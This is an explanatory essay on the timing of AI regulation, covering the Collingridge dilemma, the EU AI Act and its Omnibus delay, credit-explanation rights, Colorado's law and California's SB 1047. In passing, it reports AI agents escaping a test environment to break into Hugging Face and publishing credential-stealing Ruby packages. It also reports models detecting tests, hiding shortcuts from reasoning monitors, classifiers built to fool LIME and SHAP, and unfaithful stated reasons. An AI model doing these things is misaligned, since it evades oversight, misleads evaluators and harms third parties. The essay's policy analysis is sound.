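# Whether governments should regulate AI now or wait for more evidence

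## What is at stake in acting early or waiting

Most AI regulation is only a few years old. China issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and South Korea passed a general AI law that December. In the United States, President Biden set federal policy through a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the EU and six countries against a list of 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI's risks, and found that none had all 15.

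Governments can write binding rules for AI before its harms are well documented, or they can wait for stronger evidence. AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes far longer to collect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but it also covers much simpler software, such as a program that scores welfare claims.

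### Four things a rule can address

People who argue about "regulating AI" often have different targets in mind. One is the safety of the model itself, including whether it has dangerous abilities, whether it stays under its operator's control, and whether its developer guards it against theft. California's SB 53 addresses this kind of safety. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and requires large developers to publish their safety standards and risk assessment procedures. Lawmakers use this kind of cut-off, called a compute threshold, because they can measure computing power more easily than danger.

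A rule can also govern the use of AI in decisions about people, such as in hiring, credit, medicine or welfare. Such a rule usually concerns the agency or firm that relies on the system, and the system need not be advanced. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites SyRI, a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020 a court found that SyRI violated human rights because it was opaque and singled out poor neighbourhoods.

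Misuse of AI by people other than its developers is a separate problem. Fraudsters clone voices, and someone circulated fake audio of a candidate during the 2023 Slovak elections. The state can pursue the offender, which mostly needs no new law, or impose duties on the company whose tool the offender used. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to heavy duties of this kind because they burden firms that did not do the harm themselves.

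Finally, a rule can require an explanation of an AI system's output, so that a rejected applicant or a judge can learn the reasons for it. Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* treats a minimum of transparency as a precondition for regulating anything else. But transparency is technically difficult because researchers still understand the inner workings of large models poorly, as Bengio and colleagues note. A law can therefore more easily require an account of the procedure (what data went in, who checked the result) than a faithful account of what happened inside the model.

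The evidence differs a great deal between these four. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Waiting for more evidence is therefore a serious position on the safety of frontier models, but an odd one on deepfakes or welfare scoring, where there are already victims and court rulings.

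### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology at Aston University, set out the standard version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about or foresee them while they can still change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at once. Eguiluz and colleagues quote his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time everyone can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

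Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have forecast smog, leaded petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Chesterman describes one attempt to look ahead, a British Royal Commission of 1906 that studied the dangers of motor vehicles and ranked the dust they threw up first.

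Technologies become harder to control over time partly because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Groups also grow up around a technology and want it to continue. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on forty years of risk management, describes these groups as the main obstacle to controlling a technology later.

Collingridge responded to the dilemma by giving up on prediction and working on the other half of the problem, how to keep decisions correctable, though readers sometimes take the dilemma as proof that control is hopeless. A decision is correctable, or "corrigible", if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at small cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point to parts of his advice that later writers neglect: keep several technical options open, prefer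 designs that tolerate error, and manage entrenchment before it sets in. AI products vary in how correctable they are. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it at any time, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, once it has been released. The same test of correctability applies to statutes, which matters for the arithmetic below.

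Croy found a problem with Collingridge's remedy of flexibility. Flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to buy requires a rough estimate of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had declared that kind of prediction impossible. Croy responds that some new technologies are easier to predict than others. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

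The historical record mostly supports Croy. According to the UCLA Law Review article, industrial countries have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s, especially where a new product did damage through a familiar mechanism such as air pollution, or where engineers built precautions into the equipment, as in civil aviation. Control usually came late and then caught up. But the article includes two qualifications that bear on AI. Catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The hard cases also include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which fairly describes a general-purpose AI model.

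### Process and substantive regulation

Some rules commit a government to more than others, so its options are wider than regulating or waiting. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. For AI, a ban on releasing a certain class of model is substantive, while duties to register a model, document its tests, report incidents or protect whistleblowers are process rules.

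One argument is that if nobody knows how dangerous a model is, that may be a good reason to postpone a ban, since it could target the wrong models. But it is also a reason to require registration and reporting now, because those rules produce the missing information. If the compute threshold for these rules turns out to be a poor proxy for risk, the harm is that some firms file unnecessary paperwork.

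This argument is persuasive up to a point, but the line between process rules and substantive limits is blurry. A duty to test a model before release is a process rule, but it becomes a substantive limit if a model that fails may not be sold. Process rules can also cover much more than paperwork. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that frontier rules cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. And a process rule prevents harm only if somebody reads the reports and acts on them.

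### The case for each side

One argument for early rules is that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, as the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). A clean record is weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Evidence also does not accumulate on its own. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers will disclose what suits them until a law requires more, and add that industries have long used calls for more proof to delay regulation.

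Those who favor waiting doubt that anyone knows enough about AI's risks to target rules well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can price car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can compute odds from the rules of the game, but an AI catastrophe has no past cases or precise model to calculate from. Estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Early rules also lock in categories that may be too broad. A law that classes all uses of AI in insurance as "high-risk", for example, treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects claims. And a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a contested forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a cautionary example. The US government once put export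 controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the controls, and encryption went on to secure online banking and commerce. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, argues more bluntly that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

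Supporters of regulating AI now and supporters of waiting agree on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they call "no regret" policies because they help however AI turns out. The two camps disagree mainly about substantive regulation of frontier models.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows what that dispute depends on. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual technology or law.

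Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case it will do a total harm of 100 over two periods if nobody restrains it. A share *s* of that harm falls in the first period and the rest in the second. A rule costs society 2 in each period it applies and prevents all harm in that period. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous.

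The first case is a government that can repeal its rule. If it acts now, the rule costs 2 in the first period. The government then keeps the rule only if the technology has proved dangerous, which has a 10% chance and adds an expected 0.2, for a total expected cost of 2.2. If it waits, it has a 10% chance of suffering the first-period harm, an expected loss of 10*s*. It then adopts the rule only if the technology has proved dangerous, which again adds an expected 0.2, for a total of 10*s* + 0.2. Acting now therefore has the lower expected cost when *s* is above 0.20.

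Suppose nobody can repeal the rule. Acting then brings a loss of 4 whatever the truth is, the loss from waiting stays the same, and the threshold rises to 0.38. The value of being able to repeal the rule is the difference between 4 and 2.2, or 1.8.

The calculation so far assumes that a government that waits always responds to the evidence. Suppose it responds only 80% of the time. In the dangerous case, it then pays for the rule with probability 0.8 and suffers the remaining harm, 100(1 − *s*), with probability 0.2. Since the chance of danger is 10%, the expected loss from these two outcomes is 0.16 + 2(1 − *s*). Adding the first-period loss of 10*s* gives 8*s* + 2.16. When the alternative is a rule that nobody can repeal, the threshold for *s* drops from 0.38 to 0.23.

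| Situation | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Acting wins when *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal possible, government always responds | 2.2 | 10*s* + 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Repeal impossible, government always responds | 4 | 10*s* + 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Repeal impossible, government responds 80% of the time | 4 | 8*s* + 2.16 | 0.23 |

The example cannot settle whether to regulate AI, because its result depends on the numbers assumed. With a 1% chance of danger instead of 10%, waiting is better in the first two rows at every value of *s*. If the rule caused a loss of 10 per period, as a ban on something useful might, acting now could at best match waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about ungrounded probabilities is therefore a serious objection here. The example also assumes that the truth comes out by itself, but people learn about a technology partly by using it, and a strict rule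 can slow that learning. For this reason, economists have begun to model caps on the speed of deployment, as in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026).

The arithmetic separates the disagreement over how dangerous AI is, which may stay unresolved for years, from three questions that one can examine in actual cases: how much of the harm occurs before there is usable evidence, whether a government can undo a rule, and whether governments act once the evidence arrives.

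Waiting is riskier when harm comes before usable evidence. A cloned-voice scam has one victim and leads to a complaint, so the authorities can learn about the problem before most of the damage is done. With an engineered pathogen, the evidence and the harm might arrive on the same day, so nearly all the harm could occur before governments can use the evidence. Testing before release is meant to supply evidence sooner, but Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Climate economists face the same trade-off. In a worked model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and quick tipping points favour early action.

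Process regulation aims to reduce *s*, the share of the harm that occurs before the evidence arrives. If *s* is 0.3 and the government can repeal the rule, acting now costs 2.2 and waiting costs 3.2. If the government waits but imposes a reporting duty that costs 0.3, and the reports bring the evidence forward enough to lower *s* to 0.1, the total cost is about 1.5, less than either. If the reports contain nothing useful, the total is 3.5, the highest of the four.

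Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, that legislators can revise a rule after passing it. In the early days of steam trains, they write, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. They consider such a mistake tolerable if somebody later corrects it, but concede that legislatures tend to leave hard-won rules alone.

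The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Both regulating and waiting can involve such commitments. The environmental economist Charles Sims notes that lasting damage is a reason for stricter policy, while sunk costs and political inflexibility are reasons for laxer policy, and that the second effect is often larger. An AI law with an expiry date would weaken the second effect, but there is no comparable way to reverse the release of model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

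The case for waiting assumes that governments will act once the evidence arrives. Even Kapoor and Narayanan give reason to doubt this. They describe a US federal government impeded by veto points that have accumulated over decades, and as of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where both camps agree. Pollution control followed a similar course. According to the UCLA Law Review account, its advocates often failed in their first attempt or two and succeeded only as the damage grew.

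Inertia also makes repeal harder. If the government in the example fails to lift an unnecessary rule 20% of the time, acting now costs 2.56, and the threshold is only 0.05 when compared with a waiting government that is just as slow to act. Inertia favours acting early in this case because a leftover rule costs 2, while an unanswered danger can cost nearly 100. With a costlier rule or a smaller danger, it would favour waiting.

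As of December 2026, AI is no longer young in Collingridge's sense. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, UN News reported in July. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), shows that laws and bills on frontier models in US states and abroad have begun to converge on published safety frameworks, disclosure and risk assessment, which are largely process rules. The US Congress was already weighing "a litany" of measures in August, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), but none of the major federal bills on frontier models has become law.

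## The EU AI Act: early rules on the use of AI and on explaining its decisions

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission wanted a single law for nearly every use of AI, in place before most of those uses had spread. This makes the Act the main example of regulating AI both early and broadly. As of December 2026, the proposal's central duties still do not apply. The Commission most actively enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 proposal.

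### How the Act sorts uses of AI

Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for. Software that sorts holiday photographs is subject to almost none, but if an employer uses similar software to rank job applicants, both the employer and the software's maker have many obligations.

Article 5 bans a few practices, including social scoring, systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A company may sell a "high-risk" system if it meets the Act's requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples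 of the listed fields. Access to essential services includes credit scoring. Chatbots and generators of synthetic media are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and for most other software, companies have only a loose obligation to train staff.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells loan-scoring software to banks must run a risk management process for as long as the product is in use, check its training data for errors and bias, write detailed technical documentation, and build in automatic logs. It must design the software so that a person can oversee it and so that it reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. For most listed uses, the company certifies its own compliance. It must then register the product in an EU database, monitor it after sale, and report serious incidents. Before using the software, the bank must assess its effect on fundamental rights.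 The bank must also keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee the software.

These are mostly process rules. They don't specify which kind of model the company must build or how often its scores may be wrong. Legislators left the meaning of "appropriate" accuracy to technical standards, which came late.

The Act partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that early rules lock in overly broad categories. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must write down its reasoning, register the system, and show the assessment to an authority on request. Loan scoring does not qualify for this exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always classed as high-risk.

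### Rules for models, added midway

A large language model fits this scheme poorly, because nobody can list in advance what people will use it for. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Act at first covered only systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added a part on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. To fit this part in, they distinguished a "model", at its core a set of learned numerical weights, from a "system", a particular set-up that uses a model. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models.

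The Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, models escaping human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and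 security, and Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

This order of events left a gap in the duty to report incidents. Providers of the most advanced models must tell the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, about any "serious incident". Legislators had defined that term for AI systems and never adapted it to models. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

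The definition works well for loan software but hardly at all for a model that breaks into another company's computers. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable event. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that, on a literal reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

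The Commission has tried to close the gap by interpreting the rules. Its guidelines on models treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice has similar wording, but neither binds a company or a court. The European Commission (2025) drafted separate guidance on reporting incidents, which expressly excludes general-purpose models. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

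A sentence in the statute could fix this, but legislators left this definition unchanged when they amended the Act's list of definitions in July 2026.

### The delay

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, including loan scoring, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

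Companies began campaigning against that date more than a year in advance. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop". A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi called for a halt to the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". Draghi is a former president of the European Central Bank, and his 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that included such a delay.

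The Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states approved it on 29 June, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline that it moved.

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reasons. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems, which made compliance costlier than legislators had expected. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have complied, but without standards every firm has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy is. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also cites the wish to give companies usable standards before the rules apply. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for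 market surveillance, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Compliance costs burden small firms most. *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) estimates that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. Many large suppliers already have such a system, but the expense may put a start-up with one product out of business.

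Only Draghi argued for waiting for evidence, and he meant evidence about the drawbacks of the rules. The other arguments are about how slowly public bodies and standards committees work. No one had to wait until December 2027 to learn whether automated scoring can harm people, because a Dutch court had already ruled on the SyRI welfare system in 2020.

More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package in November 2025 as a rollback of fundamental rights. Their objection to delay is strong because part of the delay's effect is permanent. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same type and model are exempt too. The sixteen-month delay therefore increases the amount of loan-scoring and hiring software that may never have to comply. Public authorities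 that use older systems have until August 2030 to comply.

On the other side, the Omnibus shows that legislators can correct an early law and that an existing statute helps them respond to new evidence. The same package banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people, which had spread since 2024. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no adequate safeguards. Legislators took thirteen months to get from the Commission's proposal to a binding prohibition, compared with almost four years for the Act's original bans.

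### What applies in December 2026

The dates below follow the amended Act and the Commission's announcements.

| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on synthetic content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
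| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a model provider at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus extended the Office's remit to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to AI inside the largest online platforms. In those cases, the Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income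 until the company obeys.

It has few people for this work. Soares reported a staff of 145 in July, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

So far the Office has used only its mildest power, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The Commission asked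 how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, and also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. It has fined no model provider under the Act. The legal basis for a case is uncertain because the Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risk in their internal research, but some lawyers question whether the Act covers such research.

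### What an earlier EU rule did to apps and investment

The high-risk rules have no measured effects yet, so economists studying their possible costs look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper also estimates a model of demand and entry in which developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so fewer new apps mean fewer successful ones. In that model, the GDPR reduces consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

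Investment fell too. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to American firms, EU firms closed 17.6% fewer deals a week, and their average deal was 39.6% smaller.

Both results are evidence that a broad rule can discourage new products. The investment study has a comparison group but covers only the first months, when investors may simply have postponed deals. The app study covers a longer period but lacks an unaffected group, because almost any developer on a global store can reach European users, and other changes at Google in 2018 could explain part of the fall. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% in the week after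 the law took effect, and that concentration among those vendors rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site had recovered.

These studies measure the GDPR's drawbacks but don't put a value on the privacy that people gained. The GDPR also covered nearly every firm that handled personal data, while the AI Act's costly duties apply to a list of uses, so developers of games or translation tools will face few of them. The GDPR is a much closer comparison for start-ups in hiring or lending, and the fall in new apps is a reason to expect fewer of these firms.

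### A refused loan

Lending also shows what explanations European law already requires. Suppose a bank's software gives an applicant a low score and the bank refuses the loan.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorises. If a bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still demand human review, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Banks used to argue that a separate credit agency had produced the score and a human had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice largely rejected that argument in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that the score itself is the automated decision if the lender draws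 strongly on it.

The Court explained what "meaningful information" is in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the protected material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

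Article 86 of the AI Act covers a case that the GDPR can miss, in which a loan officer bases a decision partly on the software's score. The applicant may then ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This entitlement is modest, because the bank can meet it from its own records (which data it used, what the score was, how much weight the officer gave it) without describing what happened inside the model.

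It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 formally applies from August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the article that makes those systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. This gap matters less to borrowers than to job applicants. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a separate right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

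### What explanation methods can deliver

Whether a bank can comply depends on its software. A small example with invented numbers shows what the two most common methods offer.

An average applicant scores 70, and the bank lends at 60 or above. Our applicant has a low income and a missed payment, and scores 40. The score would be 60 with only the low income and 62 with only the missed payment.

*Feature attribution* divides the 30 lost points between the causes. The popular SHAP method uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors. Low income lowers the score by 10 points if added first (70 to 60) and by 22 if added after the missed payment (62 to 40), so its share is 16. The missed payment lowers the score by 8 points if added first and by 20 if added second, so its share is 14. The shares add up to 30,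 but they depend on the starting point, so a comparison with successful applicants instead of average ones would give different numbers.

A *counterfactual* instead describes the smallest change that would have produced a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form of explanation for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Here the bank could tell the applicant that without the missed payment the score would have been 60, enough for approval. It could also say that an average income would have brought the score to 62. Both statements are true, and the bank chooses which one to send. Such an explanation is close to what the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and a bank can compute one for any model it can run repeatedly.

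But the applicant has to trust the bank. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on purpose and hid it from attribution methods. These methods feed a model many artificial cases and measure how its output changes. Because the artificial cases differ statistically from real ones, the classifier could detect them and switch to harmless behaviour. The explanation therefore often named a harmless factor while the classifier judged real people by race or sex. One of the tests used German credit data.

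Language models can also write out their reasons, which looks better than either of the other methods. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested such reasons by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. This biased the models towards choosing A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. In their written reasoning, the models justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

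Newer models reason at greater length, and training can make their written reasoning less honest. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so the model would have seemed to be improving to someone who read only its reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

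Interpretability research tries to read a network's internal activity instead of relying on the text it produces. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks, because a complete account of their mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic runs monitors built on them in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank is unlikely to be able to offer a court more certainty about a language model than the company that trained it could.

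### Whether a duty to explain should wait for the technique

Governments do not need to wait for more evidence before requiring explanations of AI lending decisions. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the industry built its scoring around that duty. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they had to give accurate reasons even if their models were too complex to yield them. Simple models need not be less accurate, either. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a 2018 contest on home-loan data in which entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that a person could follow from start to finish, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

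In cases like this, a duty to explain encourages companies to choose a model they can explain, but does little to make an opaque model transparent. For a lender that wants a large language model to decide on loans, the duty to disclose the principles "actually applied", though procedural, comes close to a ban, since nobody can yet verify that the model's stated reasons are the real ones. The duty does little harm where a scorecard works as well. But complex networks read medical scans far better than simple models do, so the same duty could deprive patients of a better diagnosis, and evidence that the system works may be worth more to them than an explanation of how it works.

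Google's accident also illustrates a danger of forcing the technique. If regulators judge explanations by how reasonable they sound, companies will train models to sound reasonable. Regulators can avoid this by checking explanations against the software's behaviour. When a bank tells an applicant that a missed payment decided the case, an inspector can remove the missed payment, leave the other data unchanged, and run the software again to see whether it approves the loan. This check requires access to the system and a few minutes of computing, but no advance in interpretability.

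### Colorado

Colorado passed the closest American counterpart to the high-risk rules in May 2024. Its law, SB 24-205, covered AI that makes or substantially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and loans. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users had to carry out impact assessments. A rejected applicant would be told the main reasons, including how much the AI had contributed. The applicant would also have a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human.

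Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes and in August 2025 moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps the requirements for notice to the people affected, an explanation after an adverse decision, correction of data, and human review.

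Colorado's duty to explain thus outlasted the broader duties, much as the GDPR's right to an explanation stayed in force in Europe while the high-risk rules were postponed to 2027. Lenders already knew how to give reasons for a refusal. The cost of complying with a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination was harder to estimate, and business groups fought that duty hardest. Legislators withdrew it before it took effect, so Colorado never learned whether it would have reduced discrimination or, as opponents warned, driven start-ups out of the state.

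## The veto of California's SB 1047 and the argument for waiting

Three months after Colorado passed its law on automated decisions, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of AI models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent disasters that no AI model had yet caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Some of its opponents argued for waiting in detail and made enough predictions that readers can now check their arguments.

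### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took over a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, the original developer had to take reasonable care over the modified copies too.

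Under the bill, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to describe the developer's planned tests and the conditions for shutting the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give California's attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From January 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or autonomous behaviour that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

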